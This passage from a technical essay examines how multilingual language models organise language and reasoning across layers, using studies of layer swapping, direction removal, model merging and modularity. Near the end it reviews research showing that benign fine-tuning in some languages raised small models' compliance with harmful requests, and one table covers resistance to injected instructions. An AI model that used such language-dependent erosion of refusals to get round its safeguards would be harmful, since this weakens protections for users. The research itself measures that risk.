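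*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (Shao, Wang and Fang, 2026) compared hidden states at the last token of a question in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Towards the middle layers, hidden states for the same question in two languages became more similar, while those for different questions in one language became less similar. Near the output, both trends reversed. The middle layers therefore seem to be organised by content, whereas Martins and Dunn found organisation by language. The example also helps explain this apparent contradiction. The table shows what happens in the example when the offset shrinks from 3 to 0.5.

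| Size of the offset | Cosine, same sentence in two languages | Cosine, different sentences in one language | Nearest to own language's centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 100% |

With the small offset, translations resemble each other far more than different sentences in one language do, but every sentence is still nearest to its own centre. The two findings can therefore both be true. The centre test shows only whether the languages can be told apart, while the cosines also depend on the size of the offset relative to the content. (The offset can't be too large in the middle layers of the six language specialists, since very different inputs would tend to give gradients that disagree.)

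Real hidden states are at least roughly the sum of a fact and an offset for the language. Schut and colleagues took the states for a question such as "the capital of Canada is" in two languages and mixed them in various proportions. If the sum holds, any mixture contains the whole fact and part of each offset. The models still answered about as accurately from mixed states as from the original ones, and the proportions affected the language of the answer, with a tendency towards English. But these were short factual questions, and the sum might not hold for a long argument in which the wording affects the next step.

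The result for Llama 3.2 1B has other limits. A model with one billion weights may separate languages differently from one with eight billion. Averaging over a whole sentence also favours what stays constant, such as its language, over content that changes from token to token. Some of the difference in results could arise because Shao and colleagues looked only at the last token, where the model is about to produce its answer.

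### Taking language information out

If the middle layers don't use the offset, removing it there should do no harm. The researchers in *When Less Language is More* tested this on ten models and eleven languages. At each layer they computed the average hidden state for each language over translated mathematics problems, and found the directions in which the averages differed. They then subtracted part of each state's component along those directions:

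new state = state − λ × (component along the language directions)

A λ of 1 would remove the component completely. They used at most 0.4 in the middle layers and strengthened the component by up to the same fraction in the upper layers. In the example above, a λ of 0.4 would shrink the offset from 3 to 1.8, so the languages would remain easy to tell apart.

Average accuracy on grade-school mathematics improved in all ten models, by 0.5 to 3.5 points. Scores on tests of common sense and general knowledge also improved. Removal harmed the output language mainly in the upper layers.

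The improvements are probably smaller than they look. The researchers searched for the value of λ that gave the best results, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be higher than the original score even if the change has no effect. One Qwen2.5 model gained 2.2 points in one comparison and 3.2 in another that was nominally the same. English accuracy on the common-sense test also rose in nine of the ten models, which is odd if the method works by removing an obstacle that other languages face. Removing random directions with the same search over λ would show how much of the gain is related to language.

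A second experiment depends less on the search. In three models, accuracy on grade-school math generally rose as the researchers removed more of the language component and fell when they amplified it. At the very least, weakening language information in the middle layers does not damage reasoning.

The removal also moved the states for French, Japanese, Thai and Swahili towards the English ones, which hardly moved. With stronger removal, the models increasingly answered in English. Even the Chinese states moved towards English, although Qwen's developers trained it on a great deal of Chinese. In terms of the sum, English seems to have the smallest offset, so removing the offsets leaves every language near English. This supports Wendler and colleagues' view that the common space exists but is not centred evenly between the languages.

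The researchers changed only the states of the prompt's tokens, not those of the trace, so any real gain must come from how the model processes the question. The three Qwen3 models wrote in the question's language only about 27 percent of the time, with or without the removal, so their gains in particular are weak evidence about reasoning in other languages.

### English questions for specialists in other languages

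To test the reading of questions separately, Lasbordes and colleagues gave each native specialist the benchmarks in its own language and in English. The specialists kept reasoning in their own language without being instructed to, so the French specialist answered English questions with French reasoning traces. None of the five non-English specialists was fine-tuned on English questions, but all scored higher on the English versions, by between 1.3 points for the Spanish specialist and 5.5 for the Swahili one.

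The gain from English questions can be compared with the gain from English traces. The gain from English traces is the difference between the English-pivoted and native specialists' scores on questions in their own language. All figures are in percentage points.

| Language | English questions, all five benchmarks | English questions, general knowledge | English traces, general knowledge | English questions, competition mathematics | English traces, competition mathematics |
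|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.3 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| German | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 7.5 |
| French | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 7.1 |
| Chinese | 3.7 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Swahili | 5.5 | 17.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 12.0 |

An English question helped more than an English trace on general knowledge in every language. The English trace helped more on competition mathematics, though the two Chinese figures are too close to distinguish. General knowledge accounts for more than 60 percent of the total Swahili gain. Without it, the average Swahili gain falls to 2.6 points, less than the 3.5 points in Chinese.

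Earlier work suggests one reason general knowledge stands out. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners*, fine-tuned models in English and tested them in nine other languages. Some tasks, such as adding two numbers or drawing conclusions about invented names, needed no stored facts. On these tasks, the models often carried over more than 90 percent of their English ability in seven of the languages, after a correction for guessing. They carried over much less when they had to recall facts. Hu and colleagues hypothesise that models share their reasoning between languages but store knowledge separately in each.

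But separate storage can't easily explain the Swahili result. A specialist that reasons in English could restate a Swahili question in English and use what it had learned from English text. Yet the English-pivoted specialist scored only 66 percent on the Swahili general-knowledge questions, while the native specialist scored 79 percent on the English ones, even though it reasoned in Swahili. Most of the loss therefore seems to occur when the model reads the Swahili question. Some of it may come from the benchmark, since a badly translated question would be hard for any model.

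Lasbordes and colleagues suggest that the base model saw much less Swahili than English in pretraining, and that it represents Swahili text further from the English-aligned states on which its middle layers work best. The greater distance between Swahili and English states in the DeepSeek models fits this explanation. So does the advantage of English middle layers in the layer swap, though better training data could also account for that. But the results would look much the same if the middle layers were independent of language and the early layers converted Swahili less accurately. On competition mathematics, the model also has to read thousands of tokens of its own Swahili trace, which would explain why the language of the trace matters more there.

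Activation patching could show whether the early layers are responsible. For questions that the Swahili specialist answers correctly only in English, one could copy the hidden state at the end of the English question into the Swahili run at layer 13, where update agreement becomes high. If the specialist then answered correctly, this would show that the middle layers can use the content and that the early layers convert the Swahili question poorly. A wrong answer would be harder to interpret, because later tokens could still attend to the poorly converted Swahili question.

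## Can groups of layers be treated as separate modules?

Layer swapping makes it natural to describe the network as a reasoning module in the middle with language modules around it. A module here means a part with its own function that an engineer can change or exchange without disturbing what the rest does.

| Test | What a reasoning module in the middle layers would have to show |
|---|---|
| Location | The weights that improve reasoning are in those layers |
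| Selective damage | Damage there harms reasoning but not the model's French, and damage to the outer layers does the opposite |
| Exchange | The layers still work when moved into another specialist |
| Independent change | Further training of those layers alone changes reasoning and nothing else |

A component can pass one test of modularity and fail another. A car battery has a definite place and any driver can exchange it, but disconnecting it stops the starter, the lights and the radio. In networks, two models trained separately from scratch might each have neurons that matter only for French, yet moving those neurons from one model to the other would probably fail, because each model represents French in its own way. A layer can always be exchanged with an exact copy of itself, even if training it further would disrupt everything the model does.

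### Location

The layers that change most during fine-tuning are not necessarily the ones that carry the new skill. *Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, Navin Kumar R and Akhil P, 2026) tested this on Laya, a model with 421 million weights that answers multiple-choice questions about a text in a single pass, without generating text. Laya has a 28-layer encoder followed by a small output section that compares and scores the options. The researchers made an ordinary fine-tuned version and four specialists. Each specialist was trained on the same data as the ordinary version, plus extra examples of one kind. They then replaced the weights in one part of the ordinary version with a specialist's and measured what percentage of the specialist's gain transferred.

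| Part taken from the specialist | Misleading option names | Personnel requests | Injected instructions | Padded texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output section | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Layers 21 to 27 | 5 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Layers 0 to 13 and embeddings | 78 | 100 | 44 | 98 |
| Layers 14 to 27 | 72 | 17 | 22 | 19 |

The output section has 6 percent of the weights and accounts for about half of the squared length of each specialist's change, but it contributed none of the gain. A likely reason for its large change is its learning rate, which was four times the encoder's.

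With misleading option names, either half of the encoder alone produced over 70 percent of the gain, so neither half can be singled out as the one that contains the skill. With injected instructions, the two halves separately produced 44 and 22 percent of the gain, which suggests that the full skill needs both, but that test had only 106 items and the uncertainty is large.

The French specialist improved when it received layers 13 to 22 from the English one. This shows that transferring those layers can help, but transferring others might help too. The search over seven windows of layers partly addresses this, since replacing only early layers did little. It was not a fair test of the upper layers, because replacing them also changed the language of the traces.

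Khan and colleagues also estimated how much of a weight change is related to the skill. For the specialist in misleading names, they trained several versions with different random seeds and compared each with an ordinary model trained with the same seed. The resulting changes had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with one another, against 0.02 for a control that paired changes from two different recipes. They conclude that about 3 percent of a change's squared length comes from the recipe and the rest is seed noise. If language specialists are similar, the 60 percent of the squared update that the six languages share is a poor measure of how much of their reasoning is shared. The reasoning gain could depend on a few percent of the update, in either the shared part or the remainder.

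Their study includes a warning about cosines as well. Measured from one ordinary fine-tuned model, the changes of different specialists had an average cosine of 0.45, which looks like strong agreement. But two further ordinary models, measured from the same reference, had a cosine of 0.50. Suppose three runs end at a, b and c, which are perpendicular and equally long. Then

(a − c) · (b − c) = c · c

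and since each difference has a squared length of 2 c · c, their cosine is 0.5 even though the runs have nothing in common. The six-language comparison avoids this trap, because it subtracts the base model from which every run started and not another fine-tuned model with noise of its own.

A clear structure in a layer's hidden states is also a poor guide to where the model uses that information. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, studied how models represent the size of numbers. In Llama 3 8B, the distances between the hidden states for different numbers best matched the differences between the numbers' logarithms in the later layers. Cacioli then pushed the hidden states along the direction that encodes size while the model judged which of two quantities was larger. This shifted the answers four times as much as a push in a random direction at layer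 5, where the match was weaker, but barely more than a random push at layer 23, where the match was closest.

The contrast was much smaller in Mistral 7B, where the ratios were 2.9 and 2.3. The later layers might also use the information in a way that pushing along a single direction doesn't affect, or the model might have finished the comparison before those layers. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the similar hidden states that researchers find across languages in the middle layers, which are compatible with reasoning there but don't establish it.

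### Selective damage

*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* comes closest to a damage test across languages. The researchers fine-tuned six models of roughly 7 to 14 billion weights on English, Chinese and French. They scored each weight by multiplying it by its gradient, which gives a rough estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They used these scores to select a "core" of weights that were important in all three languages, and a set for each language that was important mainly in that language. Then they set the top 1 percent of each group to zero and examined the effects.

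Removing the core left the models unable to predict text. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity on an English test rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Removing one language's set did far less harm overall. To test whether that harm was specific to the language, the researchers measured how well each model's hidden states predicted the brain activity of 112 people, recorded as they listened to *The Little Prince* in their native language. Removing the core reduced the average correlation between predicted and recorded activity by 60 percent. Removing a language's set worsened predictions mainly for native speakers of that language, although removing the English set also affected predictions for French speakers, and vice versa.

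The language-specific sets therefore come close to passing the damage test, at least on this unusual measure. The core fails the test because removing it damages everything the model does. Removing a true reasoning module would leave a model that still writes good French but can't solve problems.

Such a core also doesn't have to be a single language-agnostic algorithm, as the researchers warn. For instance, a weight that keeps hidden states at a normal size would be important in every language and have nothing to do with reasoning. Two languages could also use the same weights in different computations. We also can't tell from the study whether a core is concentrated in the middle layers, because the researchers took the same fraction of weights from every layer.

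*Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) skipped some of the middle layers of Llama 2, reordered them, or ran them in parallel. Performance generally declined gradually, but faster on mathematics and reasoning than on tasks that depend mostly on the meaning of a text. This looks like the selective effect of damaging a reasoning module.

However, damage anywhere in the model can easily disrupt long reasoning. Suppose the damage gives each step a 0.1 percent chance of an irreparable error. A 10-step answer would avoid such errors 99 percent of the time, but a 1,000-step trace would avoid them only 37 percent of the time. Mathematics, which requires long reasoning, would therefore seem to be selectively impaired even if the damage had affected every ability equally.

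A fair test on the published French specialist would add the same relative amount of noise to layers 13 to 22 in one version and to ten outer layers in another. It would then measure each version's accuracy on mathematics, the quality of its ordinary French text, and its accuracy on a long task that needs little inference, such as copying a table. If noise in the middle layers ruined the mathematics but not the copying, and noise in the outer layers ruined the French before the other two abilities, the case for a reasoning module would be much stronger. Nobody seems to have published such a test for language specialists.

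### Exchange

The middle layers pass the exchange test more clearly than any other. Layers from the English specialist improved the French specialist, and layers from the German and Chinese specialists did no serious harm. But there are three reasons to expect this result even in a network without modules.

The specialists are all copies of one base model, and fine-tuning changed their weights only a little. If their updates were as large as the one Altaf measured for Alibaba's own assistant, a layer and its replacement would differ by only about 7.5 percent of the norm of the weights. Swapping layers between specialists would then be a smaller change than the word "exchange" suggests.

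The architecture helps too. Because layers only add to the running vector, whatever the earlier ones wrote is still there after the swap. If a layer's contribution is a tenth as long as the running vector, and the replacement layer's contribution differs from the original by 20 percent, the vector that reaches the next layer is off by only 2 percent. (Both numbers are invented, and errors can grow from layer to layer.)

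Sun and colleagues also found that a model can keep much of its ability when its middle layers run in the wrong order, so it should easily work with a slightly different version of the right layer in the right place. The middle layers don't all do the same thing, though, since filling the middle of the network with copies of a single layer was the most damaging change they tried.

These reasons explain why a swap does no harm, but not why English layers raise accuracy when German and Chinese ones don't. That difference is still the best evidence that the swap transferred something specific. The English layers may have improved the model's reasoning, or they may only have lacked the damage caused by training on translated text.

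### Averaging whole specialists

Averaging tests the same idea without choosing any boundaries between layers. If each specialist's update is a common part m plus a remainder r_i, and the remainders are equally long and perpendicular to one another, the average of six updates is

average = m + (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_6) / 6

Averaging the six specialists' updates keeps the part they share in full and reduces the squared length of the rest to a sixth of what it was in one specialist. If the cosine between updates is 0.6, as in the middle layers, the shared part makes up 90 percent of the average update's squared length. If it is 0.1, which is only a guess for the outer layers, the shared part makes up 40 percent. What only the French specialist learned remains at one sixth of its original strength, mixed with what is specific to the other five. Averaging should therefore preserve a common way of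 reasoning and weaken each model's bias toward its own language.

Mofakhami and colleagues saw roughly this when they averaged five specialist models made from a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights. Each specialist was trained to reason in English and in two languages from one region, such as German and French or Hindi and Bengali. The merged model's accuracy was competitive, possibly the best of the methods they compared, but its reasoning traces were entirely in English.

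The result supports the decomposition, but it is weaker evidence for a language-agnostic core than it might seem. All five specialists had trained on English traces, from a collection of about 1.7 million, while each other language contributed at most 5,000. They therefore shared the ability to reason in English, which is all a merged model needs if it always reasons in English. Its good accuracy doesn't show that German and Hindi reasoning had anything in common.

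The specialists seem to have learned something narrower than a general rule to reason in the question's language, because averaging should have kept such a rule and it didn't. Other results from the same experiment also suggest this. On grade-school mathematics in languages outside their reasoning data, models trained on English and one other language wrote their traces in the question's language 14 percent of the time. The figure was 35 percent for models trained on English and two others, and 60 percent for a single model trained on English and all ten others. This joint model also kept reasoning in the languages it had trained on, so one set of weights can support reasoning in all of them.

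A cleaner test would use the six published specialists of Lasbordes and colleagues, only one of which was trained on English. Layers 13 to 22 of the five non-English specialists would be averaged and put into the French one, which would keep what the middle layers have in common and leave the French outer layers unchanged. If the common part is responsible for the reasoning, accuracy should hold steady or even improve, as it did when Jang and colleagues averaged image models that differed only in their random seeds. A clear drop would mean that the French model also depends on something specific to its own middle layers.

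### Merging without agreement

Merging can give good accuracy even when the updates differ. In *Improving Training Efficiency and Reducing Maintenance Costs via Language Specific Model Merging*, Dmonte, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B in English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese for each of three tasks. The updates for the same task had low cosine similarity across languages, even between related ones such as English and German, though the researchers had expected them to be similar.

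This doesn't necessarily contradict the agreement of 0.6 among the six reasoning specialists, because the two experiments differ in nearly every respect that could matter. Dmonte and colleagues used low-rank adapters, whose random starting points can make cosines small even when the training data is identical. They trained on only 3,000 to 5,000 examples per language, which were probably not translations of one another. They also compared each update as a whole, which would hide agreement confined to the middle layers. Their result is consistent with the suspicion that translated content causes much of the specialists' agreement, but can't confirm it.

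Yet merging worked about as well as training one model on all the languages together in two of the three tasks. The best of several merging methods scored 80.0 percent on common-sense questions, against 79.5 for joint training, and the scores for summaries were almost identical. Merging scored 72.4 on judging whether a text is positive or negative, and joint training scored 75.0. Dmonte and colleagues don't report Llama's scores before fine-tuning, so some of this success may be what the model could already do. Merging only the European languages, or only the two Asian ones, brought no consistent benefit.

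Averaging also doesn't weaken every skill in proportion to its update. When Khan and colleagues averaged their four specialists, each specialist's change was reduced to a quarter of its strength, but the averaged model kept 52 percent of the gains. Adding all four changes at full strength kept only 42 percent and lowered general accuracy by 9 points. Training one model on all the data produced 116 and 120 percent of the gains in two runs. A skill that survives averaging could therefore belong to the common part or be a specific skill that still works at reduced strength. The choice of language seems much more sensitive to weakening. It can flip completely when a preference becomes slightly too weak, because a trace that begins in English tends to continue in English.

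### When the specialists write different languages

Merging works much worse when the models produce text in different languages. In *One Model to Translate Them All*, Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to translate between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu, each on 5 to 10 million sentence pairs. They used several methods to merge the four models that translate into English and, separately, the four that translate from English.

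The table gives average BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

| Model | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 10.8 | 2.3 |
| Each specialist on its own language | 32.6 | 18.2 |
| Best merged model | 22.1 | 3.6 |
| One model trained on all four languages | 17.9 | 11.2 |

Merging kept about half of the gain from fine-tuning when all the models wrote English, but less than a tenth when they wrote four different languages. This is partly because the base model translated those four languages poorly. With German, French, Arabic and Ukrainian instead, which the base model already translated better, the best merged model scored 20.9, compared with 19.4 before fine-tuning and 24.8 for the specialists. Its performance no longer collapsed, but it kept only about a quarter of the gain.

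To find out where the models become incompatible, Gain and colleagues compared their hidden states with a measure called centred kernel alignment, or CKA. It compares the relationships between sentences and not the hidden states themselves. For each model, one averages the hidden states of each sentence at some layer, subtracts the mean over all sentences, and computes the dot product of every pair of sentences. CKA is the cosine between one model's table of dot products and the other's. If the rows of the matrices A and B hold the two models' centred states, this is the same as

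CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ × ‖BᵀB‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Suppose that model A represents four sentences as (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the first two are opposites, as are the last two. If model B represents them as (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the first sentence is the opposite of the third, and the second of the fourth. Each model's table of dot products between sentences has eight nonzero entries, all 1 or −1, but only the four on the diagonal match, so CKA is 4/8, or 0.5.

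A high CKA doesn't prove that layers are exchangeable. Suppose B's states are A's with every sign reversed. All the dot products stay the same and CKA is 1, but averaging the two models' states would give zero for every sentence, and a layer trained on A's states would receive the negative of its usual input. Specialists made from the same base model are unlikely to differ this much, but CKA could also fail to detect smaller rotations.

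The specialists that translate from English had an average CKA of 0.97 with one another across layers 12 to 27 of 36, measured on the translated text. The average was still about 0.80 at layer 35 but fell to 0.18 at layer 36, the last. The specialists that translate into English still averaged 0.84 at the last layer. The specialists also activated nearly the same neurons, with similar frequencies, throughout the middle and upper layers. Gain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning doesn't create a separate subnetwork for each language, and that merging fails because the models organise their output differently at the very top of the network.

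The similarity in the middle layers fits well with a largely shared process there. But the drop at the last layer is not very surprising, because that hidden state is almost the prediction itself, so it has to differ between a model about to write Hindi and one about to write Tamil.

The same study contains a better test of whether the top of the network causes the failure. Gain and colleagues took the merged model that translates from English and replaced its last layers with those of the specialist for the target language.

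| Layers taken from the specialist | Average BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6 |
| The last one | 4.2 |
| The last three | 6.2 |
| The last five | 7.2 |
| Five chosen at random, none of them among the last five | 4.2 |
| All | 18.2 |

Restoring the last layer, where the similarity falls sharply, recovered only 4 percent of what merging had lost. Restoring the last five layers recovered 25 percent, while restoring five lower layers recovered 4 percent. The top layers therefore matter more than others for writing a particular language. But three quarters of the loss remained. The merged embeddings, which stayed in place, may account for some of it, but the lower layers must also contain much that each language needs, even though they look almost identical by CKA. These results suggest that layers become gradually more language-specific towards the output, with no clear boundary between modules.

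### Changing one part alone

The hardest requirement for modularity is that an engineer can change one part without side effects. Knowing where a function is isn't even enough to know where to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) showed this for single facts. To locate a fact, the researchers garbled the model's input and then restored the hidden states at different layers to see which brought back the right answer. To edit the fact, they changed the weights of one layer so that the model gave a new answer. Edits to the layers where the fact seemed to be worked no better than edits to other layers.

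Dmonte and colleagues' adapters would be convenient modules if each affected only its own language. The researchers retrained the English adapter for the positive-or-negative task with 5,000 more examples and merged it with the four old ones. The English score rose from 65.1 to 68.4, but the German score also rose, from 75.6 to 78.1. Scores in the other languages changed by less than a point. With 500 test examples per language, the German change could be due to chance. If it was real, retraining the English adapter also improved German, which an engineer who meant to change only English would not have predicted.

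Mofakhami and colleagues took a model that reasons in English and trained it further to reason in other languages. It learned to write in the right language but became less accurate, and it sometimes mixed unexpected languages into its reasoning traces.

Safety training offers a different kind of test. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 1,000 harmless questions and answers in English and translate them into eight languages. They checked by hand that the English examples had nothing to do with safety, then fine-tuned six small models on each version and measured how often the models complied with 440 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of English requests the models complied with, averaged over three training runs.

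| Model | Before fine-tuning | After English data | After Portuguese data | After Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30 | 66 | 72 | 77 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35 | 38 | 50 | 51 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83 | 70 | 73 | 37 |

If fine-tuning on translated material mostly changes a process common to all languages, and refusal depends on that process, then the language of the training data should hardly matter when the test is always in English. This is roughly true of Gemma 3 1B, where compliance more than doubled for all three training languages. In Llama, however, the change was about four times as large after Portuguese or Hindi data as after English data. In Qwen, Hindi data lowered compliance by 47 points and English data by 13, though Hawkins and colleagues suspect that this model, the smallest, was simply getting worse at answering anything.

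Effects also depended on the language of the test. Training a larger model, Gemma 3 4B, on English data hardly changed how often it complied with harmful requests in English, but after training on Portuguese data, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Changes in general knowledge, measured by a standard test, didn't explain the changes in compliance.

This is evidence that the same content can have different effects in different languages. It is weaker evidence against a shared reasoning process, because refusal may depend partly on language-specific layers that recognise harmful requests. Translation quality is probably not the main cause, since native speakers judged 17 percent of the Irish translations they checked to be inaccurate, but no more than 2 percent in any other language. The models were small, with at most 4 billion weights in the main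 experiments. The researchers trained adapters at an unusually high learning rate, although a gentler setting also changed compliance.

Hawkins and colleagues also measured how much training changed the difference between the hidden states for harmful and harmless requests, about 80 percent of the way up the network. In five of the six models, training on English data changed this difference most, yet the English-trained versions often stayed closest to their original rate of compliance. Here too, the size of an internal change was a poor predictor of its effect on behaviour.

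A hybrid made by layer swapping therefore needs its own safety tests in every language it serves. None of the benchmarks Lasbordes and colleagues used to test their swapped models measures refusals, so we can't tell from their results whether a French specialist with English middle layers would refuse harmful requests as reliably as either parent.

### The case for approximate modules

This standard is arguably too strict. If a module had to be something that can change without affecting anything else, hardly anything in biology would qualify, yet physicians still find it useful to distinguish the heart from the lungs. A group of layers might be worth treating as a module if exchanging it has mostly the intended effect and the side effects are limited enough to find by testing.

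The evidence for modules in this looser sense is fairly good. The middle layers are compatible across specialists, and the upper ones have more influence on the language of the output. A change learned in one copy of a model can also work in another. When Khan and colleagues added a specialist's change to ordinary models trained with other seeds, it produced 61 to 103 percent of the original gain, depending on the skill, and lowered general accuracy by an average of 1.7 points. Updating a single module can also save time. After new English data arrived, Dmonte and colleagues needed 1.0 hour to retrain one adapter and merge it again, compared with 3.8 hours to retrain a joint model.

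Gain and colleagues propose a design based on approximate modules, in which all languages share the same merged lower and middle layers, and the requested language determines which set of top layers runs. This design is far from working for difficult languages. By their own numbers, it would score 7.2 with five restored layers, well below the 11.2 of a model trained on all four languages together.

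In the same study, complete updates for each language were much more exchangeable than groups of layers. Gain and colleagues trained a low-rank adapter for each language, covering the whole depth of the network, and left the base model unchanged. Switching adapters according to the language gave an average of 18.0, nearly the same as four separate models, while merging the adapters gave almost zero. The switched adapters pass the exchange test almost by design, because each one always runs with the base model it was trained on and without the others.

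To count as modules, groups of layers must allow predictions about models that nobody has tested yet. The window from layer 13 to layer 22, chosen for French, also worked in German, Spanish and Swahili without a new search, but failed in Chinese. This makes it a reasonable rule of thumb, but an engineer using it would still have to measure both the accuracy and the language of the traces for each new specialist.
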